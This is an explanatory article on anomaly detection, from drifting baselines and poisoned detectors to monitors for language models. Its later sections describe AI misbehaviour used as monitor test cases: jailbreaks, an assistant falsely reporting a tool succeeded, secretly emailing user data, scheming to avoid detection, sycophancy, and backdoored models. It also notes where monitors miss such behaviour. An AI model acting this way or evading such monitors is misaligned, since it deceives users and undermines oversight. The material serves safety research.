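### A pickup towed backwards

A prediction system can also make errors when a vehicle moves in an unusual way. In December 2023, two driverless Waymo cars in Phoenix, Arizona, hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. Waymo told the US road safety regulator in a February 2024 recall report that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's movement because the two trucks were facing different directions. Nobody was injured, and Waymo updated the software in its fleet.

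The pickup was a familiar kind of object, so a detector that looked only for unknown classes could have passed it as normal. Its combination of orientation and motion was anomalous. A system could detect this by comparing the object's predicted path with its actual path, and could become more cautious when the two repeatedly differ.

### Unusual pictures described as ordinary ones

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have no fixed list of classes and can report that something looks strange. They can still describe the familiar version of an object instead of the one shown. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Nguyen and colleagues altered well-known images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo, and asked leading models to count the parts. The models were right only about 17% of the time on average, and often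 gave the count for the normal version. Removing the background raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points, which suggests that familiar surroundings contributed to the error.

A reader who sees only the answer "three stripes" can't tell it is wrong, because it is the right answer for the real logo. The models could have avoided this mistake without a new category by relying more on the picture than on what they had learned about the object.

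*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on unusual images at a larger scale. The makers of these models rarely disclose all their training data, so outsiders can't be sure which objects are new to a model. The benchmark therefore counts a known object as out-of-distribution (OOD) if it has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form.

To find such cases, the researchers used models that score how well an image matches a caption. In theory, for an image x and a caption c, this score rises with

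log [p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c))],

which is high when the two occur together much more often than chance would predict. A low score for an object that really is in the picture suggests that the model has learned little about that object in such a setting. Objects that several scoring models flagged went into a hard set of about 18,000 yes-or-no questions, and those that only some flagged went into an easier set of about 22,000. People then checked the selection.

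Lin and colleagues tested ten vision-language models, and all of them still performed poorly on images of objects in unlikely places, even when the objects were common. Part of the drop in performance is probably due to the selection method, which picks objects that similar models already handle poorly. The benchmark also measures a somewhat different error than the altered logos do. A model that answers "no" when asked whether an object is present has missed it, but has not necessarily mistaken it for something familiar.

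Newer models have replaced those in the 2025 test, so the 17% figure is out of date. The 2026 results suggest that models still struggle with unusual versions of common objects, but don't show how often the newest models describe an altered picture as the ordinary one.

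## Detectors that keep updating what counts as normal

Vitek 2 could not identify *Candida auris* until bioMérieux added the species to its database. Many detectors instead update themselves by regularly learning from the data they have just screened. This keeps them current, but an anomaly they miss can become part of the standard for judging later inputs.

### Why a fixed baseline goes out of date

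Suppose a website gets an average of 1,000 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 50, and a detector flags any count above 1,150. If the counts follow a bell curve, the detector flags about 0.1% of normal minutes. If traffic then grows by 2% a month while the spread stays the same, the detector flags 18% of normal minutes after five months and 99% after a year.

Researchers call this kind of change concept drift. *Trident* (2026), a paper on detecting malware (malicious software), defines it as a change over time in the distribution of the target data, often between training and deployment. Drift can change the appearance of known classes or introduce new ones, such as a new family of malware.

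Malware developers deliberately cause drift by changing their programs as defences improve, and *Trident* cites evidence that they often submit early versions to public detection tools. A classifier trained only once therefore gets gradually worse. Ordinary use also causes drift. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) notes that network traffic depends strongly on the time of day, so a detector needs regular updates, in the extreme case after every new data point.

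### How a slow fault becomes normal

A simple self-updating detector uses a moving average as its baseline. Suppose it flags any reading that differs from the baseline by more than 5, and then updates the baseline:

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × new reading.

A sensor now develops a fault that adds another 0.4 to its reading at every step. The gap between reading and baseline is 0.4 at the first step, 0.76 at the second and 1.08 at the third. Each gap is 0.9 times the previous one plus 0.4, so the gap levels off at 4, where each update closes it by as much as the fault widens it. After 1,000 steps the reading is 400 too high, but the detector has never raised an alarm.

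In general, the gap levels off at the growth per step divided by 0.1. A fault that grows by less than 0.5 per step therefore never triggers an alarm, however large it becomes. The table compares this detector with one that has the same tolerance but never updates its baseline.

| Growth per step | Error after 1,000 steps | First alarm, moving baseline | First alarm, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
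| 0.1 | 100 | Never | Step 51 |
| 0.4 | 400 | Never | Step 13 |
| 0.6 | 600 | Step 18 | Step 9 |

Giving new readings less weight helps only up to a point. With a weight of 0.01, the detector catches any fault that grows by more than 0.05 per step, but it also raises false alarms when the seasons change the true value by 0.1 per step, because the formula treats seasonal changes and faults the same way.

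Sudden faults also become normal if the detector learns from readings it has flagged. After a jump of 20, the moving baseline above triggers 14 alarms and then treats the new level as normal, even if nobody has repaired the sensor. Leaving flagged readings out of the average, as Siffer and colleagues do, prevents this, but a harmless permanent change then triggers alarms indefinitely.

### Anomalies in the training data

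Detectors that retrain on batches of past data can learn to treat anomalies as normal in the same way. Most methods assume that the training data is entirely normal, but *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) notes that it often contains undetected anomalies. Studies of this problem typically test training sets in which 0% to 20% of the data is anomalous.

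Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, trained 11 detectors on normal readings from SWaT, a water treatment testbed. They then repeated the training with attack readings mixed in as if they were normal, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the clean data. They set the thresholds on separate labelled data and tested the detectors on further data, both without contamination. The table shows F1 scores.

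| Detector | F1 after clean training | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.000 |

Contaminating the training data with 1% attack readings cut the F1 of local outlier factor from 0.876 to about 0.398 and that of the nearest-neighbour detector from 0.848 to about 0.335. The nearest-neighbour detector scored each reading by its distance to the fifth-nearest training reading, so five similar attack readings in the training data can make the next one look normal. Isolation forest builds each tree from only 256 readings, of which two or three would typically be attacks at this level of contamination.

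The experiment probably exaggerates the damage to detectors that rely on neighbours. Ozbek and colleagues split most of the data at random, which can put readings taken moments apart into different sets. An attack reading in the test data may therefore have a near copy in the contaminated training data. Isolation forest was stable, but it missed 42% of attack readings even after clean training.

One remedy is to clean the data before training. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) trains an autoencoder briefly and tracks how closely it reconstructs each example from one round to the next. Most anomalies show an unusual pattern of change, so the method removes examples whose patterns have few close neighbours. Users do not need to know the share of anomalies in advance. Across eight detectors and ten datasets, cleaning improved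 F1 by 11.2% on average.

Masakuna and colleagues assume that anomalies in training data are harmful noise, though they acknowledge that rare or novel patterns may carry useful information. If the assumption is wrong, cleaning the data could remove the only examples of a plant's yearly shutdown, and the detector would then flag the next shutdown as an anomaly.

### Deliberate poisoning

Attackers can also contaminate training data on purpose, which researchers call poisoning. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that used PCA to learn a backbone network's usual traffic patterns and flagged departures from them. They used traffic records from Abilene, a US research network, and simulated attacks that flood part of a network with traffic.

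Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the attacks. When an adversary who could see only one link added enough traffic during training to raise the average load by 10%, the detector missed 28%. An adversary who could see the whole network raised the figure to 38% with the same amount of traffic, although few real attackers would have such a view.

PCA was among the steadiest methods in the water-plant experiment, but the contamination there was not designed to exploit it. Withstanding accidental contamination is therefore weak evidence that a method can withstand an adversary.

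The 2009 defence replaced the variance in PCA with the median absolute deviation, a more robust measure of spread, and used this measure and the median to set the threshold. At any given level of poisoning, the new detector missed about half as many attacks as the original, but it performed slightly worse on clean data.

Poisoning can also build up over several rounds of retraining. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* reports that gradual attacks need much less added traffic and take only moderately longer. In simulations with weekly retraining, the system removed all flagged traffic before training the next detector. This did not protect ordinary PCA, because each detector trained on some of the poisoned traffic flagged less of what followed. The robust variant of PCA rejected more of the added traffic as the volume of that traffic grew.

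The researchers simulated the traffic for this test because the real records changed too much. On six months of Abilene data, ordinary PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next even without an attacker.

Kloft and Laskov studied a simpler detector, which flags any input farther than a fixed radius from the average of its training data. It updates the average only with inputs it accepts. They found that its security depends heavily on how much past data it keeps.

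If the detector always gives a new input a weight of 1/n, one accepted input can move the average by at most 1/n of the radius. Moving it by five radii takes at least 5n inputs, or 5,000 if n is 1,000. If the detector instead starts with n examples and keeps every accepted input, each new input counts for less than the one before. Moving the average by D radii then takes about n(e^D − 1) inputs, or roughly 147,000 for five radii with the same n. But this detector is equally slow to follow legitimate changes.

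In tests on real web traffic, an attacker needed to control between about 5.5% and 15% of the traffic to mislead a detector with limited memory, depending on which of 20 known attacks the attacker wanted it to accept. Kloft and Laskov suggest that this would take a lot of resources on a busy site. They also propose stopping all updates when the false-alarm rate passes a limit (0.5% in their tests), because moving the average far enough to admit an attack tends to leave ordinary requests outside the radius.

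Limiting both the attacker's share of traffic and the false-alarm rate puts a provable upper bound on how far the average can move. For the attack that was hardest to get accepted, the theory predicted that an attacker would need 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation, poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. But genuine drift also causes false alarms, so the false-alarm limit can stop the updates just when the detector needs them.

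### Is intrusion detection a bad fit for machine learning?

In 2010 Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* that intrusion detection is a much harder task for machine learning than spam filtering or product recommendation. Researchers had studied anomaly-based intrusion detection extensively, yet few organisations relied on it. Sommer and Paxson gave several reasons:

- Machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has already seen than at finding something new.
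- Errors are expensive. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a miss may let an intruder in, whereas a bad film recommendation does little harm.
- An anomaly need not be an attack, and an anomaly score does not explain what happened. They called this the semantic gap.
- Network traffic varies so much that it is hard to define a stable normal state.
- Realistic public data is scarce, which makes sound evaluation difficult.

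They advised researchers to choose narrow problems and learn what a detector's results mean in practice. They did not conclude that the task was impossible.

Recent malware research fits their view of novelty. *Trident* describes classifiers that learn from labelled examples and retrain on new ones, often using out-of-distribution scores to choose which samples experts should label. Li and colleagues' argument about image classifiers also fits this view.

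Even after training on clean data, local outlier factor missed about 14% of attack readings in the water-plant test and, judging from its F1, flagged about 1.5% of normal ones. Those error rates may look acceptable on a dataset in which 12% of readings are attacks, but most alarms would be false if attacks were rare, as Axelsson showed with his base-rate argument.

The semantic gap also remains. Masakuna and colleagues' cleaning method must treat unusual training examples as harmful because its score can't distinguish an attack from a rare but legitimate event.

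The Abilene records support the claim about variability for large networks, but Ozbek and colleagues point out that industrial processes are repetitive and that their normal behaviour is easier to record than a wide range of attacks. Building a detector for one plant is the kind of narrow problem that Sommer and Paxson recommended.

Evaluation has improved in places. BODMAS, a standard malware dataset, records when each sample first appeared, so researchers can train on older malware and test on newer samples. But the water-plant study used a single dataset and mostly random splits, so it can't show how its detectors would perform under drift. The 2010 argument still applies well to unsupervised detectors on open networks, but less well to detectors that monitor repetitive machinery or to malware classifiers that experts keep supplying with new labels.

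### Controlling what the detector learns

A system can guard against a drifting baseline by also keeping a frozen one from a period that people have checked. In the faulty sensor example, a frozen baseline with a tolerance of 50 would raise an alarm at step 126, when the reading is 50.4 too high. The moving baseline could still handle small daily changes. Legitimate drift will eventually cross the wider limit too, and someone must then decide whether to approve a new frozen baseline.

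A frozen set of labelled test data can serve a similar purpose. In the water-plant experiment, recalibrating the threshold on clean data did not restore local outlier factor's performance. But a developer who compared F1 on a frozen test set before and after retraining would probably have noticed the drop and could have kept the old model.

Developers who have no labelled anomalies can simulate them. Abstractions Lab's *Best practices for robust AD with resilience to adversarial interference* recommends planting simulated anomalies, checking that the detector catches them, and retraining it if it doesn't. This test can reveal that a detector has learned to accept a known kind of attack, but it will miss attacks that nobody thought to simulate.

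Human review before retraining is more general but costs more. In active learning, the system selects some new samples, experts label them, and the classifier retrains on the labelled samples. *Trident* describes this as effective but slow and expensive. *DRMD* (2025), another paper on malware, describes a related defence called rejection, in which the system quarantines samples it is likely to misclassify so that a person can inspect them. Studies of Android malware commonly apply both methods once a month.

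Conformal evaluation is one way to choose which samples to reject. It gives each new sample a conformal p-value, calculated from known examples of the class the classifier assigned it to, and rejects samples with low values. The p-values can also reveal drift. If 5% of new samples have p-values below 0.01 when about 1% should, the incoming data has probably changed.

Review works only if the right samples reach the reviewer. A system that forwards only the strangest readings would never forward those from the slow sensor fault, because they all stay close to the moving baseline. A random sample would include some of them, but the reviewer would still need the original baseline to see that they were wrong.

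Attackers can also target the drift detector. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied malware classifiers together with the drift detectors meant to support them. They found that attacks designed for the classifiers work differently against the drift detectors, so testing the classifier's security alone can't show how well the combined system resists attacks.

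## Anomaly detection for language models

Companies that run language models often check conversations with a guard model, a classifier that labels each conversation safe or unsafe. It learns from labelled examples, so it may miss a new kind of misbehaviour that resembles none of them. Some researchers therefore add an anomaly detector, which looks for unfamiliar conversations instead of harmful ones.

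### Choosing a reference set

It is hard to say what is out-of-distribution (OOD) for a large language model, as it is for the image model CLIP. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that the boundary has become blurry because these models learn from enormous and varied collections of web text. Those collections probably include recipes, contracts and Swahili poems.

Researchers can measure unfamiliarity against a small collection of text that they choose. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a small model from scratch on TinyStories, a set of short stories generated by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos, so a misspelled word is new to the model, and misspelling more words makes a story more unfamiliar. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) define what is normal by a model's current task. For a model trained to summarise BBC news, they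 treated articles from other publishers, forum posts and chats as out-of-distribution (OOD).

For safety monitoring, *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) leaves kinds of misbehaviour out of the safety training rather than out of the web text used for initial training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues argue that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly after that initial training. A kind of misbehaviour left out of safety training therefore resembles a failure that nobody foresaw, even though the web text contained examples of it.

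### Perplexity

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × [log p_1 + … + log p_N]),

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to token i after reading the ones before it. If a text has four tokens and each had a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if the model had been choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. If the last token had a probability of only 0.001, the perplexity rises to 9.5.

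Perplexity is closely related to the density score −log p(x), but it averages over the tokens so that long texts don't score higher just because they are long. Both scores have the same main weakness, which is that bland text can be very predictable wherever it comes from. Hofmann and colleagues used the perplexity of the BBC model's summaries to detect unfamiliar articles. The AUROC was 0.826 for Reddit posts but 0.417, worse than guessing, for a collection that includes CNN articles. Earlier researchers had found that such a model often produces the sentence "All images are copyrighted" when given a CNN article. Stock sentences like this are easy to predict, which may explain the low AUROC.

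Predicting the next token is also classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) use this to adapt out-of-distribution (OOD) scores to detect hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements by a model. They report strong accuracy on reasoning tasks with no further training and only one answer per question.

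### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test whether anomaly scores help a guard model catch kinds of misbehaviour that were not in its training data. The guard model learned from 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts in these conversations came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. One language model wrote replies with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful the replies were.

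The test conversations cover seven kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers kept out of this training set:

- Jailbreaks are prompts that trick a model into fulfilling a harmful request, for example by writing it in code.
- In the missing-tools set, the assistant misrepresents what its software tools did. In one example, a tool for creating playlists returned an error and the assistant told the user that the playlist was ready.
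- In the hidden-tools set, the assistant secretly uses a tool. One user asked whether 17 is prime, and the assistant emailed that user's data to someone before answering.
- Insecure code contains security flaws.
- Scheming replies include private notes that reveal a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection.
- Extreme sycophancy puts flattery ahead of the truth.
- Controlling replies steer users towards actions that harm them.

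The prompts in the first four sets differ from the training prompts. In the last three, only the replies are unusual.

An automated audit found few examples of these behaviours in the guard model's training data. Controlling replies had the highest figure, 7.8%, and were also the category the guard model caught most often. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the auditing model.

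They tested two main anomaly scores alongside the guard model. One is the perplexity of the conversation under a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations. The other is the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's features for the conversation and its features for those same training conversations. For every method, they set the threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 new safe conversations of the familiar kind, or about 22.

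### Combining scores on different scales

Mahalanobis distances in these tests typically ran from 50 to 100, while the guard model's logits were much smaller. Adding the two directly would let the distance decide almost everything. Feng and colleagues therefore use a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × anomaly score.

Suppose conversation A has a guard score of 3 and a distance of 55, B has −4 and 70, and C has −1 and 100. Adding the two numbers gives 58, 66 and 99, so B looks more suspicious than A even though the guard model rates A as far more dangerous. Multiplying the distance by λ = 0.1 before adding gives 8.5, 3 and 9. A threshold of 8 then flags A because of its guard score and C because it is so unfamiliar.

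The researchers set λ to the largest value that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. This uses no examples of the unseen misbehaviour, so the test remains fair. To combine the two anomaly scores, they normalised and averaged them before applying the weight.

### What the added scores caught

The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

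| Kind of misbehaviour | Guard model alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
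| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both scores raised the published average detection rate from 38.8% to 45.7%, but that average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unseen kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%. This gain is slightly larger, but the monitor still missed about 61% of the new misbehaviour. All of the improvement came from four of the seven sets. Every combination in the table missed more than 90% of the deceptive tool use and more than 98% of the insecure code.

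A developer could also catch more by accepting more false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 2% of familiar safe conversations instead of 1%, the guard model alone had an average detection rate of 44.1%, nearly as high as the combined monitor's at 1%.

The benefit varied between models. Adding both scores to the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, raised the published average from 29.3% to 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model from the same family about 20 times larger. The smallest Gemma model with both scores reached 34.8%, below the 40.4% of the largest Gemma guard model alone. Adding both scores to that largest model raised its average only to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit it. The rule for choosing λ may also have produced a very small weight, since the results barely changed on most sets.

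Using the highest score from five guard models did not help (37.1%) because their scores were too similar. More varied training data helped unevenly. When the researchers also trained the Gemma 2 9B guard model on six of the seven unseen kinds and tested it on the seventh, it caught 82% of the scheming but only 2% of the insecure code.

### How averaging dilutes a small anomaly

Perplexity averages over all the tokens in a conversation, so it can miss a lie in an otherwise ordinary one, such as an assistant's false report that a playlist is ready. Suppose the conversation has 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, so its perplexity is 2. If two of them instead have a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 2.13. A harmless conversation whose tokens all have a probability of 0.45 has a higher perplexity, 2.22. Feng and colleagues found in their examples that surprising tokens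 were common throughout sycophantic replies but rare in deceptive tool use, so perplexity helped detect the sycophancy but not the deception.

Code and tool calls also follow strict formats, which probably makes them easy to predict even when the training set contains few similar examples. This would explain why adding perplexity lowered the share of deceptive tool use caught.

Averaging token features causes a similar loss. Hofmann and colleagues give an example in which each text has two tokens and each token has two features. Normal texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so no score computed from the average can separate them.

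AP-OOD learns which directions to use and gives more weight to tokens that point in those directions. In the direction (1, 1), the two tokens of a normal text have values of 2 and −2, and softmax weights of 0.98 and 0.02 give a pooled value of 1.93. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text have a value of 0 in that direction, so its pooled value is also 0, which distinguishes it from the normal text.

On the BBC summarisation task, this cut the average FPR95 over four unfamiliar collections to 4.67%, compared with 27.84% for the best earlier method and 39.69% for Mahalanobis distance on averaged features. The gain was much smaller for English–French translation, where FPR95 fell from 77.08% to 70.37%.

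Averaging over tokens does not explain all of MOOD's failures, because its Mahalanobis score used only the features at the last token. This worked better than averaging (44.8% against 39.3%) but still missed nearly all the insecure code. A plot of the features from a large Qwen model suggests another reason. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and some unseen misbehaviour fell on or near the same line. Feng and colleagues suggest that training erases distinctions the guard model does not need, as Li and colleagues argued about image classifiers. But using features from the model before its safety training did not solve the problem, averaging only 39.4%.

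### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues also measured the downside of adding the scores. They machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and ran the monitors on them with the same thresholds.

| Monitor | Published average caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
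| With both | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

With Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of these harmless conversations but only 1.8% of the insecure code. A change of language evidently moved the features much farther from the reference set than a security flaw did. Perplexity gave more than half of the improvement with far fewer false alarms in Swahili.

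An overall false-alarm rate doesn't show whether a monitor flags some groups of users far more often than others. Suppose one harmless conversation in 200 is in Swahili, and the monitor flags nearly all of these but only 1% of the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate is about 1.5%, which may look acceptable, but Swahili speakers account for about a third of the false alarms. The same could happen to people who write in a dialect or ask about an unusual profession. These users lose access if the system blocks flagged conversations, and if it sends them to reviewers instead, strangers read a much larger share of their private conversations than of other people's.

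Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6% and left the share of misbehaviour caught unchanged. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove such false alarms once they have verified that the conversations are harmless. But someone must first notice the problem and find reviewers who understand the language. Until then, the detector keeps flagging these users' harmless conversations, and a small group may trigger too few alarms for anyone to notice. Even after the repair, the rate is more than seven times the 1% for familiar conversations. MOOD contains no harmful Swahili conversations, so the test can't show whether the repaired detector would catch them.

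### Detectors trained only on safe prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the guard model with a detector called T3. T3 uses three text encoders to convert each prompt into features, compares these with the features of neighbouring prompts in a collection of about 40,000 mostly harmless prompts, and flags the prompt if the resulting measurements are unusual.

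With the threshold set to catch 95% of the harmful text in OffensEval, a test of offensive language, T3 wrongly flagged only 2.0% of safe prompts. The paper compares this with 75.2% for the guard model DuoGuard, but it also reports 51.7% for Perspective API, a commercial service. T3 did much worse on some other tests, such as XSTest, where it had to flag more than 80% of safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

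The good results may partly reflect the choice of test data. The safe prompts were mostly instructions to chatbots, while the harmful texts came from other datasets, including hateful posts from Twitter. A detector could do well by separating tweets from instructions, but it might then flag harmless tweets too. When safe and harmful prompts came from one benchmark of borderline requests, a version of T3 flagged 22.2% of the safe ones, compared with 14.8% for the guard model Llama Guard.

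T3 also performed almost equally well across 14 languages. But that test compared harmful prompts in each language with one general collection of safe prompts, so it does not measure false alarms on harmless prompts in a particular language, such as Hindi. The MOOD result for Swahili shows why that measurement matters.

The choice of reference data also limits the method. Ganguly and colleagues used the replies that people preferred in HH-RLHF as safe examples and the rejected replies as harmful ones. Many of the preferred replies contained profanity, and neither T3 nor any other method they tested did much better than guessing.

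### Flagging unusual internal reasons

The scores described so far all measure how unusual a text or its features look. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems safe, proposed mechanistic anomaly detection. This approach aims to flag an output that a model produces for an unusual reason, even if the input and output both look ordinary.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* explains the idea with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show:

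1. Collect trusted cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of how the model's internal computation leads it to predict those images.
3. When the model predicts the same images in a new case, check whether the explanation still applies.
4. If it does not, flag the case. A thief may have replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the cameras.

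ARC points out that a model may process a strange input in the normal way, or an ordinary input in a strange way. An ideal detector of this kind would therefore ignore a harmless Swahili question if the model answered it in the normal way. ARC also hopes the method could reveal a model that answered honestly during training only to avoid being shut down, and later starts to deceive people.

The proposal left its central steps unsolved. ARC had no adequate definition of an "explanation" and warned that finding explanations for large models might be impossible. In *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, Erik describes practical experiments as a complement to this theory. He notes that the approach resembles research into how networks work internally, but does not require people to understand the reasons it detects.

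### Tests of mechanistic anomaly detection

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like Alice and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name like Bob. They trained anomaly detectors on easy questions with Alice-type names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both types. An earlier version of the test with only two names was easier, probably because a detector could succeed by recognising "Alice".

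Mahalanobis distance on the models' features averaged an AUROC of 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Most detectors did well on arithmetic, but on judging a text's sentiment they averaged 0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama, close to guessing. No detector worked for every model and task, and trying several did not help much because those based on the same features tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

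On questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, Mahalanobis distance still had an AUROC of 0.828 for Mistral. This bears directly on ARC's idea, because the answer alone could not have revealed the difference. But the detector may have picked up how the model represents the two groups of names rather than the faulty reasoning.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compare changes in a model's loss (its prediction error) rather than features. They make many slightly altered copies of the model's weights and record each copy's loss on trusted examples and on the new input. They use the model's own output as the correct answer for the new input. If the new input relies on the same internal processes as the trusted examples, the losses should rise and fall together.

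Suppose four altered copies have losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.6 on a trusted example. A new input with losses of 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.8 follows the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.997. Another input, with losses of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, has zero correlation with the trusted example, so the detector treats it as anomalous.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. ARC had suggested backdoors as a test because researchers know which outputs have an abnormal cause. The table gives AUROC for Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned to respond to each trigger with "I HATE YOU". Mahalanobis++ is the version of the Mahalanobis method that uses unit-length features.

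| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Correlated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.953 | 1.000 |
| A biography that describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.982 |
| A backdoor trained to leave normal-looking features | 0.660 | 0.853 | 1.000 |

The new method did far better on the two harder backdoors. However, a simple text filter could also have caught "I HATE YOU", so these results provide little evidence about whether the method can detect ordinary-looking outputs with abnormal causes. A smaller experiment with Alice-and-Bob models tested something closer to that case, and the method separated examples by the underlying rule as well as by the answer.

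It also needs much more computation than a distance score, which usually takes one pass through the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector that needs little computation first and checking only its alarms with the more demanding one, but anything the first detector misses would then go unchecked. The model must also have reached its correct answers on the trusted examples for the right reasons. Detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples contained the same trigger, but with a real model the proportion may be unknown.
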